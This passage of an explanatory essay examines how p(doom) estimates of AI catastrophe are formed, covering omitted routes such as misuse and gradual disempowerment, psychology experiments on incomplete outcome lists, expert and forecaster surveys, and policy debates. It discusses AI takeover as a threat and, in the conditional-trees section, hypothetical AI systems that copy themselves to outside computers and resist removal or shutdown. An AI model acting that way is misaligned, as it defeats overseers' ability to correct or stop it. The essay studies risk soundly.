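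This outcome lowers the probability of extinction but not of an AI takeover. It lowers the probability of existential catastrophe only if life under AI is good enough, or free enough, that humanity keeps its prospects. In its November statement, OpenAI treats human control over the future as worth preserving for its own sake, which makes the statement stricter than Cappelen and colleagues' definition of doom.

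### Routes to catastrophe that low estimates leave out

Low estimates can omit outcomes too. Many of them, including Carlsmith's 5% and Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6%, cover only the risk from AI systems that act against human wishes. Quoting the 2.6% as Bentham's Bulldog's whole p(doom) leaves out roughly three-quarters of the risk he sees.

Deliberate misuse is the most familiar of these other routes. Axios lists biological weapons, devastating cyberattacks and attacks on critical infrastructure among the dangers researchers mean by doom. Dung notes that arguments about misuse are separate from arguments about misalignment, so an estimate based on only one can miss the other. Better alignment may not help much, because an AI system that does exactly what its user wants is more dangerous in the hands of someone who wants to kill people.

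Most misuse would fall far short of an existential catastrophe, though it could still do great harm. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, for example, describes a series of hacks in late 2026 that involved AI or were suspected of involving it, at a time of major technology outages. For misuse to end in extinction, somebody would have to want that result or cause it by accident, obtain a system capable of it, and get past every defence. Permanent tyranny would only require a small group to have AI that could replace the soldiers, police and officials whose refusal to obey has brought down dictators in the past.

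Gradual disempowerment can happen without a hostile AI or a malicious person. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles better and more cheaply, institutions can prosper without most people and have less reason to serve human interests.

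The process could then reinforce itself. A company that kept human managers might lose business to one that didn't, and a government that protected human jobs might fall behind its rivals. Wealth from automated companies could influence politics, and politicians could remove the remaining limits on automation. Each step might look reasonable to the people who took it. By the time most people wanted to reverse the process, their strikes, taxes and votes might no longer give them the power to do so.

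Slow change also gives people time to notice and respond, which a sudden takeover would not. Citizens of democracies could tax automated companies or reserve some decisions for humans while they still had the power to. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore also depends on competition between companies and between countries defeating such efforts. The 2026 slowdowns offer some support for this, because even companies that wanted to go slower worried about what their rivals were doing.

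AI research may be an early example of people's role shrinking. METR found that human researchers at Anthropic remain in charge and mostly use AI as an assistant, but it saw signs that AI would soon contribute more without human help. OpenAI now acknowledges a version of the broader danger, saying that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned superintelligence.

These routes remain possible in several of the outcomes that critics say high estimates leave out. For example, even if many AI systems kept one another in check, competition among their owners could still push everyone else aside.

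## What experiments and surveys show about such estimates

Psychologists have measured how people's probability estimates change when a list of outcomes is incomplete. Their experiments were about cars and hospital patients, but they test the mistake that critics see in high p(doom) estimates, which is leaving out other outcomes. The results show that low estimates can involve the same mistake.

### Branches removed from a fault tree

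A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to judge the safety of systems with little accident history, such as stores of nuclear waste. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how people respond when branches are missing from a tree for a car that will not start.

They asked college students to think of 100 trips delayed because a car failed to start, and to say how many of the delays each cause was responsible for. One group saw six named causes and a catch-all branch, "all other problems". Two other groups saw only three of the named causes and the catch-all. Everyone read that the named causes probably didn't cover all the possibilities. The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics who had about 15 years' experience. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in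 *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results:

| Who answered | Causes removed | Catch-all on the full tree | Catch-all if people had allowed for the removed causes | Catch-all they actually gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

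The 46.8% is the 7.8% plus the probability that students with the full tree gave to the three removed causes. Students with the shorter tree gave most of that probability to the causes still listed. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, but the mechanics gave the catch-all about half of what it should have had, compared with 30% for students with the same tree. Only 29 mechanics took part, so the difference may be chance. The comparison also relies on another group's opinions rather than repair records. It shows that people's answers depended on the diagram, but not which group knew more about cars.

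This supports Dung's doubt about catch-all branches. The students were given a catch-all branch and warned that the list was incomplete, but they still assigned the catch-all far too little probability. The same mistake could greatly change an estimate about AI. In an invented example, doom has a 90% chance in the futures somebody describes and a 10% chance in a catch-all that covers the rest. If the catch-all should get 46.8% but gets 14%, the estimate of doom is 79% when it should be 53%. If doom instead has a 10% chance in the described futures and a 90% chance in the catch-all, the same mistake gives 21% when the answer should be 47%.

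A second study by the same researchers found that people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. Someone who lists only a few routes to an AI catastrophe may therefore underestimate its total probability and misjudge how that probability is divided among the routes.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people give too little weight to the catch-all category in a fault tree. People may fail to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which problems belong in which category, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Failing to think of an outcome could mislead both the author and the readers of an AI scenario, while misplaced trust could mislead only the readers, because the author knows how the list was made.

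### How a description changes a probability

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In the theory, each description has a certain support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. Somebody who compares a hypothesis A with its alternative B gives A the probability

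P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support. Describing the parts of an event usually increases its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten or makes familiar ones more vivid.

The theory therefore allows either side of an argument to be inflated. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a detailed description raises the support for an outcome by half:

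| What the person reads | Support for doom | Support for survival | Judged p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither outcome in detail | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Ways AI could destroy humanity | 45 | 70 | 39% |
| Ways humanity could survive | 30 | 105 | 22% |
| Both | 45 | 105 | 30% |

The evidence about AI is the same in all four rows. Someone who has read only a detailed takeover scenario has reason to suspect that their estimate is too high, or too low if they have read only about the ways humanity might survive.

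Doctors show the effect in their own field. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995), 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read the same description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a list with three more named diagnoses, including appendicitis. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, while those with the long list gave the same possibilities a total of 69%. The probability given to gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

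The researchers then asked 52 doctors in Tel Aviv about a man of 67 who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor judged only one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so consistent answers would add up to 100%. The doctors overestimated the probability of whichever outcome they were asked about because nobody had spelled out the others. For the same reason, if interviewers asked one expert about extinction by AI, another about a permanent halt and a third about successful alignment, the answers could add up to well over 100%.

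Asking people about doom does not necessarily raise their estimates of it. Redelmeier and colleagues asked one group of medical students how likely a heart patient was to survive his hospital stay, and another group how likely he was to die during it. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. People overestimated an outcome when someone had described it, but not when they were merely asked about it. This suggests that the question "What is your p(doom)?" is less likely to distort an answer when asked on its own than after an hour of discussing engineered plagues.

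The effect can also change decisions. In another test, students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. When the description named sinusitis as one possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32% did, though both versions said many diagnoses were possible.

Later research found that adding detail doesn't always raise the probability people assign to an event. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai describe experiments in which people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". People who hear weak or atypical examples may think about those and forget stronger ones. A scenario such as Yudkowsky's microscopic machines could therefore make people who find it implausible less worried about AI.

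In four experiments with 1,115 people, Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that people judged an event more likely when the examples of it were varied than when they were similar. Asked how likely an Italian businessman was to visit a European city in the coming month, for instance, people gave higher answers when the example cities were in different parts of the continent than when all three were in eastern Europe. By analogy, a list with a rogue AI, an engineered plague and a slow loss of human influence should worry people more than a list of three rogue AIs.

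These experiments don show how to correct a published p(doom). The participants spent a few minutes on an unfamiliar case, whereas Yudkowsky has thought about AI for decades and has written about the outcomes his critics describe. Long study might keep a person from forgetting an outcome, but it might also make the outcomes they study more vivid than the others. The mechanics' answers suggest that experience helps only partly.

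### Answers given with near-certainty

The Oregon researchers also tested how often people are right when they feel sure. They asked 66 people which of two causes of death was more common, and the odds that their answer was right. People who give accurate odds of 100 to 1 should be right 99% of the time. The participants were right 73% of the time at those odds, 81% at 1,000 to 1, and 90% at a million to 1 or more. A second group heard a lecture on probability first and did somewhat better, but was still right only 84% of the time at 1,000 to 1.

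Yampolskiy's 99.9% is equivalent to odds of 999 to 1 in favor of doom, and the strong optimist's 0.01% in Cappelen and colleagues' paper is equivalent to odds of 9,999 to 1 against it. Choosing between two causes of death is a very different task from judging the future of humanity, so 81% is not an estimate of how often Yampolskiy is right. But the result is a reason to distrust extreme numbers in either direction unless the person giving them has a good record at that level of confidence, and nobody has such a record on extinction.

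Experts did no better in one case that Slovic and colleagues describe. Seven well-known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation gave way, and each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the ranges did. The engineers were all judging the same embankment, so their misses don't count as seven independent errors.

Slovic and colleagues also list common reasons why experts underestimate the chance of an accident, including overlooking that one cause can disable several safeguards. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran close together. A low p(doom) calculated by multiplying the chances that several safeguards fail could be too low for the same reason.

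### What AI researchers answered in 2023

AI Impacts ran what became the most quoted survey on the subject in 2023. It drew answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. The survey divided respondents at random among three versions of a question about extinction:

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
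| Humans' inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

People often quote the survey as "median 5%, mean 14.4%", which is correct only for the version with a time limit.

A catastrophe from loss of control is one kind of catastrophe from AI, so it can't be more likely than all kinds together. Yet the median estimate for it was 10%, compared with 5% for all kinds. Support theory would predict this if naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. The effect may be smaller than the medians suggest, because people favour round numbers and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers. The means differ by about three percentage points.

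The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. Among the 1,321 people who answered the general version, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). One answer of 70% adds as much to a mean as fourteen answers of 5%. A journalist can therefore truthfully report either that a typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5% or that researchers put it at 16% on average.

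The survey is evidence of what AI researchers thought in 2023. It doesn't show that they had estimated the risk accurately, since most had trained in building AI systems and few had a record of forecasting. It contradicts the idea that only a handful of campaigners take extinction seriously, but the median estimate is far below the figures that Yudkowsky, Soares and Yampolskiy give.

### The tournament of 2022

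The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies how to make better predictions, ran a tournament from June to October 2022 on threats to humanity before 2100. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then worked in teams that mixed the two groups. FRI awarded prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

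| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI leaves at most 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |

The experts' figure for extinction is about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups argued for months and had a financial incentive to persuade one another, but the gap narrowed only slightly. Both here and in superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report the following year, people with good forecasting records gave much lower figures than people who study AI.

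The experts may have given higher estimates because they know things about AI that the superforecasters don't, or the superforecasters may be better at resisting a vivid story. Selection also plays a part, since people who think AI could kill everyone are more likely to make a career of studying the danger. The tournament results can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody will know the outcome of the main questions until 2100.

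Some of the shorter-term questions have already been settled, and FRI reported in 2025 that both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four questions about AI's performance on difficult tests, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

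This weakens the argument that p(doom) must be low because superforecasters say so. They were less accurate than the experts about AI, the subject on which the two groups disagreed most. But faster progress raises a forecast of extinction only by making dangerous AI more likely to arrive before the forecast's end date. Even if that chance doubled, the superforecasters' 0.38% would rise to 0.76%, still a quarter of the experts' figure. The rest of the gap depends on what powerful AI would do, and the mathematics olympiad provides no evidence on that. FRI also did not find that people who did well on the questions already settled were noticeably more or less worried about extinction.

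FRI also tested whether the form of a question changes the public's answers. People who gave a percentage put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at a few per cent. Others saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was below one in a million. A percentage encourages people to choose a whole number, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. The examples of rare events lower people's answers by making tiny probabilities seem normal. Since changing the format moved the median by a factor of more than ten thousand, surveys of the public are very weak evidence of how large the risk is, and only slightly better evidence of how large the public thinks it is.

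### Why worried and sceptical forecasters disagree

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical to spend eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for the source of their disagreement. It published the results in 2024. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

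The participants disagreed about how probable the outcomes were. The sceptics had heard about the dangers, and the worried group had heard every alternative the sceptics could describe. If forgotten outcomes had caused most of the gap between their estimates, eight weeks of reminders should have narrowed it more.

Part of the gap came from the deadline and the definition. The two groups' estimates for this century differed by a factor of more than 160, but when FRI asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was about 30% and the worried group's about 40%. The sceptics expected AI to become powerful more slowly and thought people would have time to respond, but many of them did not expect humanity to stay in charge forever.

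The two groups also started with different views on who had the burden of proof. The sceptics saw the extinction of a widespread, adaptable species within decades as an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence. The worried group thought that creating something more intelligent than people was obviously dangerous, and that anyone who called it safe should have to show why.

Koçak and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without bringing anyone together. They used several language models to extract the arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, and human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. They then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from different speakers, and 82% of the 9,182 pairs contradicted each other. The speakers disagreed mostly about what AI would be able to do and what that would cause, and seldom about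 present facts or whether extinction would be bad.

The podcast guests also tended to give only one line of argument for a conclusion. Of 1,943 conclusions on all topics, 118, or about 6%, rested on more than one. When a speaker explains a single route to catastrophe, or a single reason for confidence, listeners have to think of the others themselves, and the fault-tree experiment suggests that they will not do it well. But guests may not mention everything they considered in an interview, so this can't show that their private estimates left anything out.

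FRI tried another method of making such disagreements easier to settle, called conditional trees. Its researchers asked specialists in AI risk which events over the next few decades would most change their estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100. The researchers arranged these events in a tree, then asked how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it did or did not happen.

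Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana's friend Dev has a p(doom) of 10%. He thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system will copy itself to outside computers by 2030 and resist removal for a month. If that happens he will raise his estimate to 26%, and if it doesn't he will lower it to 6%. These answers are consistent, because

0.2 × 26% + 0.8 × 6% = 10%

The question is informative because Dev expects the answer to change his estimate by an average of 6.4 percentage points, with a 20% chance of a 16-point change and an 80% chance of a 4-point change. FRI found that questions from its trees were more informative by this measure than popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

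Anyone who uses a tree of this kind has to state in advance what would lower their p(doom). A worried person who can't name such an event may be giving the safer branches no real weight. Sceptics may likewise be ignoring the dangerous branches if they can't name anything that would raise their estimate. But FRI's earlier study suggests that good questions of this type are hard to find. Even the most useful event its 22 participants identified, a finding by independent testers that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down, would have closed only a small part of the gap between them.

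### What 241 language models answered

On 6 November 2026, Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, put the general question from the AI Impacts survey to 241 language models from 33 developers. He asked each model for a probability, a range, the most likely cause and a short explanation, and ran every query five times.

| | Language models | AI researchers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 241 | 1,321 |
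| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5–15.8% | 0–70% |

Counting these as 241 more opinions would be a mistake, because the models learned from much of the same writing, including the survey itself and probably many of the figures that prominent people have given. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Aaron and Max made the same mistake when they averaged their forecasts of rain without noticing that one already contained the other. Kauk thinks the answers are probably an average of what people have written, changed somewhat by how companies train models to respond, and warns that they could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

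He sees two patterns that a simple average would not explain. More expensive models gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) to 13.2% at $16. Price roughly tracks ability, so more capable models may assess the danger more accurately. Alternatively, larger models may retain more of what worried people have published. Newer models didn't give clearly higher estimates, which counts against the first explanation because they are usually more capable than older models at the same price.

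Many models can reason at length before answering, and Kauk tested them at every reasoning setting. More reasoning hardly changed the best estimate, though the longest setting raised the top of the range by 2.7 percentage points compared with a medium one. If the models were weighing the arguments for themselves, extra reasoning should move at least some of their estimates up or down. An estimate that stays near 10% however long a model reasons looks more like a remembered number.

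Kauk's wording may also have affected the answers. His prompt described four causes of an AI catastrophe, with examples such as engineered pathogens and autonomous weapons, because he wanted the models to choose the most likely one. It didn't describe any way that humanity might survive. The survey's question didn't include these causes, so the models and the researchers answered slightly different questions. If models respond to descriptions as people do, the list could have raised their estimates. Kauk used only one prompt, so his results can't show whether it did.

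The models chose loss of control over AI as the cause in 88% of answers and almost never chose malicious use. That is closer to the emphasis of Yudkowsky, Soares and Carlsmith, whose arguments were presumably in the training data, than to any survey of what has gone wrong so far. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates and asking them again. If their answers then varied widely, the 10% would have come from the training data.

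## Whether a single figure should be given at all

Yudkowsky appears on nearly every list of p(doom) values, but he wishes people would stop asking for them. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his complaint in full. He says he spent two decades telling people not to swap invented AGI arrival dates at parties, and just when they seemed to be listening, they started swapping p(doom) figures instead.

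He has five objections. The most important for policy is that a useful figure has to be conditional on what people do. Two people might both put doom at 60%. One thinks the risk is 90% if AI companies carry on as they are and 10% if governments stop them. The other thinks it is 60% whatever anyone does. Only the first has a reason to campaign for a halt. The example also illustrates his second objection, that people with the same number can have very different ideas of how AI will develop.

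Yudkowsky also avoids percentages in his own thinking. He has a rough feeling for the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, and suspects that forcing such intuitions into numbers can damage a person's thinking. On a log-odds scale, doubling the odds of survival is always the same amount of progress. Doubling odds of 1 to 99 raises the chance of survival from 1% to 2%, while doubling even odds raises it from 50% to 67%. Someone can therefore ask whether a project would double the odds without knowing what the odds are. When a reader argued that one of his essays had encouraged the use of p(doom), Yudkowsky answered that the essay was about changing the log-odds and never gave an absolute number.

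His other two objections are that most people have no training in giving accurate probabilities, and that they treat the number like an astrological sign. A reader of the post had likewise noticed that people with a high p(doom) often say anyone with a low one should be ignored, and vice versa. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda declined to give an interviewer his figure because he wasn't confident in it and thought the custom of asking made such numbers seem more important than they are.

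Another reader found it odd that someone with such strong opinions about AI takeover would object to giving its probability. This reader constantly estimates the risk under specific assumptions, for example that AI systems are scheming or that a responsible company has a three-year lead. Such estimates are close to what Yudkowsky asks for in his first objection, so the two disagree less about conditional estimates than about whether to combine them into a single figure.

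### Asking for a policy instead

Instead of asking people for a probability, Yudkowsky would prefer to ask, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" Someone who answers "a worldwide ban on large training runs" reveals much more about how they think AI works than someone who answers "60%".

Readers of the post found several problems with the question. It is unclear whose policy Yudkowsky means, since the United Nations, American regulators and the heads of AI companies can do very different things. If either of two policies would be enough on its own, neither is necessary. No policy prevents extinction with certainty, so people need to know whether the goal is to reduce the risk to 10% or to 1%. One reader compared the question to asking someone in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France for 50 years.

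A defender answered that "replace the hinge" is a helpful reply to someone who asks what it would take to fix a door, even though a new hinge might not work. But a carpenter can base that advice on experience with many doors, while nobody has seen a policy on superintelligence succeed or fail.

Stating a target would make the question clearer. One reader suggested keeping the risk from AI no higher than the background risk of nuclear war. However, anyone who wants to know whether a policy meets that target still has to estimate the risk under that policy, so Yudkowsky's question replaces one unconditional probability with several conditional ones.

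### Whether governments should rely on such figures

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to governments using forecasts of AI risk, but not to forecasting as academic work or as a help to companies. They argue that a democratic state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine. They consider three methods of estimating p(doom) and think nobody has one that could justify a particular figure to a sceptic.

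An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these indicates how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

Scientists can also calculate a risk from a theory, even if the disaster has never happened. They estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact by extending the pattern of thousands of smaller impacts, and they use data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

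The remaining basis for a figure is expert judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' explanations and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. They also worry that forecasters will move their estimates towards published ones, and so could come to agree without learning anything new.

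Forecasters can point to their records instead. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record can't show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly between zero and 100%. One always reports the true value. The other does too, but never goes below 1%. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and for those events the cautious forecaster's extra penalty averages 0.01²/3. Across all events, the extra penalty is

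0.01 × 0.01²/3 ≈ 0.0000003

Luck changes the score on a single event by about 0.3, which is a million times as much. Averaging over N forecasts reduces the effect of luck by a factor of √N, so telling the two apart takes about a million squared forecasts, or a trillion.

The figure of a trillion forecasts assumes that the two forecasters predict different events. If they predicted the same ones, most of the luck would affect both equally, and something like 100,000 forecasts would be enough. That is still far more than anyone makes, so the argument is a good reason not to trust a track record to distinguish 1% from one in a million. The argument is weaker for large errors, since someone who gives 50% to events that happen 5% of the time will look bad after twenty forecasts. Even so, a good record on elections may be little evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

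The essay drew several replies. In Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the podcast's host, Liron Shapira, called the essay a basic misunderstanding of how probability expresses belief. This seems too harsh, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities to unique events and doubt only that these particular estimates are reliable. Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, defended such forecasts as useful for policy in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). According to a summary of her argument, she thinks numbers let people see who is consistently right about AI progress, and that they work best alongside written scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasts of AI progress, so her argument is a better defense of forecasting than of any particular p(doom).

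A reader of the essay made a more damaging reply. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development, saying these would probably increase existential risk. The reader asked how they could know that if the risk is so hard to estimate, and whether policies should also be worthwhile if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, so they discuss why estimates might be too high but not why they might be too low. This burden of proof is defensible as a political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

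A government can use conditional estimates to compare the risk under its current rules with the risk under rules it is considering. Another reader thought probabilities were useless here because AI has no realistic baseline. One can estimate the risk from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it, but a world with no AI safety work is unrealistic, since companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them. A comparison between two sets of rules doesn't require that baseline.

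### Cowen and Alexander on uncertainty

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (March 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee where AI will lead, just as no one at the start of the printing press or the age of fossil fuels had much idea of what would follow. He recommended "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He supported work on alignment and had funded some of it, but he wanted AI development to go ahead.

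Cowen also made a version of the objection that other outcomes are left out. He argued that destroying something is easier than creating it, so a story in which everyone dies is short and easy to tell, while a story in which society adapts has thousands of parts that nobody can fit together in advance. He therefore expects people to become more pessimistic the longer they argue about the future. Two months later, in an interview announced in his *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he said that people who expect AI to destroy humanity needed a more convincing case and were too ready to give the state more power.

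Scott Alexander answered in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to argue that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Not knowing what it would do wouldn't reassure anyone.

Alexander couldn't tell exactly how Cowen got from uncertainty to going ahead with AI, so he tried several possibilities. Cowen might be relying on the fact that no invention has ever wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But Alexander could reply that whenever a more intelligent human species evolved from an older one, the older one died out, which suggests a risk near 100%. Someone would have to argue for using one comparison over the other.

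Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. Alexander lists things the aliens in his example might want, such as to study us, convert us to their religion or buy uranium. If he thought of a hundred and only one was to kill everyone, that wouldn't make the risk 1%, because the outcomes aren't equally likely. If it did, he could halve the risk by thinking of another hundred.

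Cowen is right that each detailed scenario is improbable, but p(doom) is the combined probability of many such scenarios. Alexander's estimate of 33% could consist of 33 scenarios with a 1% chance each.

Alexander adds that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This rule has the same weakness as counting the aliens' motives, because the result depends on how the outcomes are divided. Doom gets 50% if the only other outcome is survival, but extinction gets a third if survival is split into survival under AI rule and survival with humans in control, and all three outcomes are treated equally.

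Cowen and Alexander disagree mainly about the futures nobody has described. If these have a combined probability of 60%, and half of the other 40% ends in doom, the total risk could be anything from 20% to 80%, depending on how likely doom is in the undescribed futures. Cowen gives a reason to think doom is unlikely in them, since the futures that are hard to describe are mostly ones in which society keeps working. Alexander is right that ignorance alone doesn't make doom unlikely, but neither of them estimates how likely it is in these futures.

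Cowen also argued that the world cannot stay as it was, because rival states and other technologies will bring upheaval whether or not America slows down AI. He therefore wants to compare going ahead with the dangers of holding back. Yudkowsky would reach the opposite conclusion, but he too wants people to compare the results of different choices.

### What people learn from asking

Shapira offers a modest defence of p(doom). He gives his own figure as 50% in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*. He would agree that discussing the exact number was a waste of time if everyone's answer were between 10% and 90%. But he says that more than a third of his guests either reject the question or give an answer outside that range, and that their views on policy often follow from this.

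Shapira's main example is a debate on whether to ban superintelligence, Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025). Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants a ban until scientists agree that superintelligence will be safe and the public supports building it. Ball, a policy analyst who had worked in the White House, opposes a ban. Shapira says that Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%, and that the debate became much clearer once they had given these figures.

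The numbers probably explain a lot of that disagreement, but not all of it. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ball said that a democratic government is meant to react to what the public wants rather than act in advance. Someone with that view might oppose a ban even at a much higher p(doom). Some people would support a ban even at 0.1%, because a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people comes to eight million expected deaths.

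*In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends the question as a way to start a conversation. If an employee of an AI company answers 80%, the next topic should be what people in that job ought to do. If the answer is below 1%, the author assumes that the employee probably doesn't know the arguments. That is a poor assumption, because the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study spent eight weeks with the arguments and still had a median of 0.12%. The author also recommends asking employees why they gave their answer, which is more useful than guessing.

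In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King prefers telling the public that AI is risky to giving them a probability. He argues that people came to worry about climate change, nuclear war and asteroids without having to accept unfamiliar probabilities, and that an audience that finds the danger strange will also find the numbers strange.

Describing the risk in words can hide a large disagreement. Alexander asked whether Cowen's "distant possibility" meant 33%, 5–10% or 1%, and Cowen's post doesn't specify. People who refuse to give a number still act as if the risk were above or below some level. But numbers can also hide disagreement. Lina Khan, then head of America's Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that label.

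### A figure for each policy

People who give a single p(doom) have to predict their own choices as well as everyone else's. This hardly matters for most people, because nothing they do will change the risk by much, but it matters for a president or the head of an AI company. If the leaders of two countries each announce that the other will probably race ahead, each gives the other a reason to race. Someone may also give a low p(doom) because they expect people to be careful, and others may then take the low figure as a reason not to be careful.

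An estimate is therefore clearer when the forecaster names the event, the period and any condition, says whether it is an independent impression, and gives separate figures for a few policies. Suppose an adviser, Noor, tells her government that, on her own reasoning, she puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 50% with no new rules. She puts it at 40% if companies must pass independent tests before training larger models, and at 25% if every major country halts such training until researchers can align superintelligence. Her colleague Omar gives 10%, 8% and 5%. They agree that tests would reduce the risk by a fifth and a halt by half.

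The government values the loss from a catastrophe at 100 units. On the same scale, tests would cause a loss of 1 unit and a halt would cause a loss of 10, mostly from lost growth and delayed medicines. The expected loss is 100 times the probability of catastrophe, plus the loss caused by the policy.

| Policy | Expected loss on Noor's figures | Expected loss on Omar's figures |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 50 | 10 |
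| Tests | 40 + 1 = 41 | 8 + 1 = 9 |
| Halt | 25 + 10 = 35 | 5 + 10 = 15 |

Noor should recommend a halt and Omar should recommend tests. If p is the risk with no new rules, tests are better than nothing when the 20p they prevent exceeds their cost of 1, which happens when p is above 5%. A halt prevents a further 30p and costs a further 9, so it is better than tests when p is above 30%. Raising the estimate from 10% to 50% therefore changes the choice, but raising it from 10% to 25% or from 50% to 95% does not.

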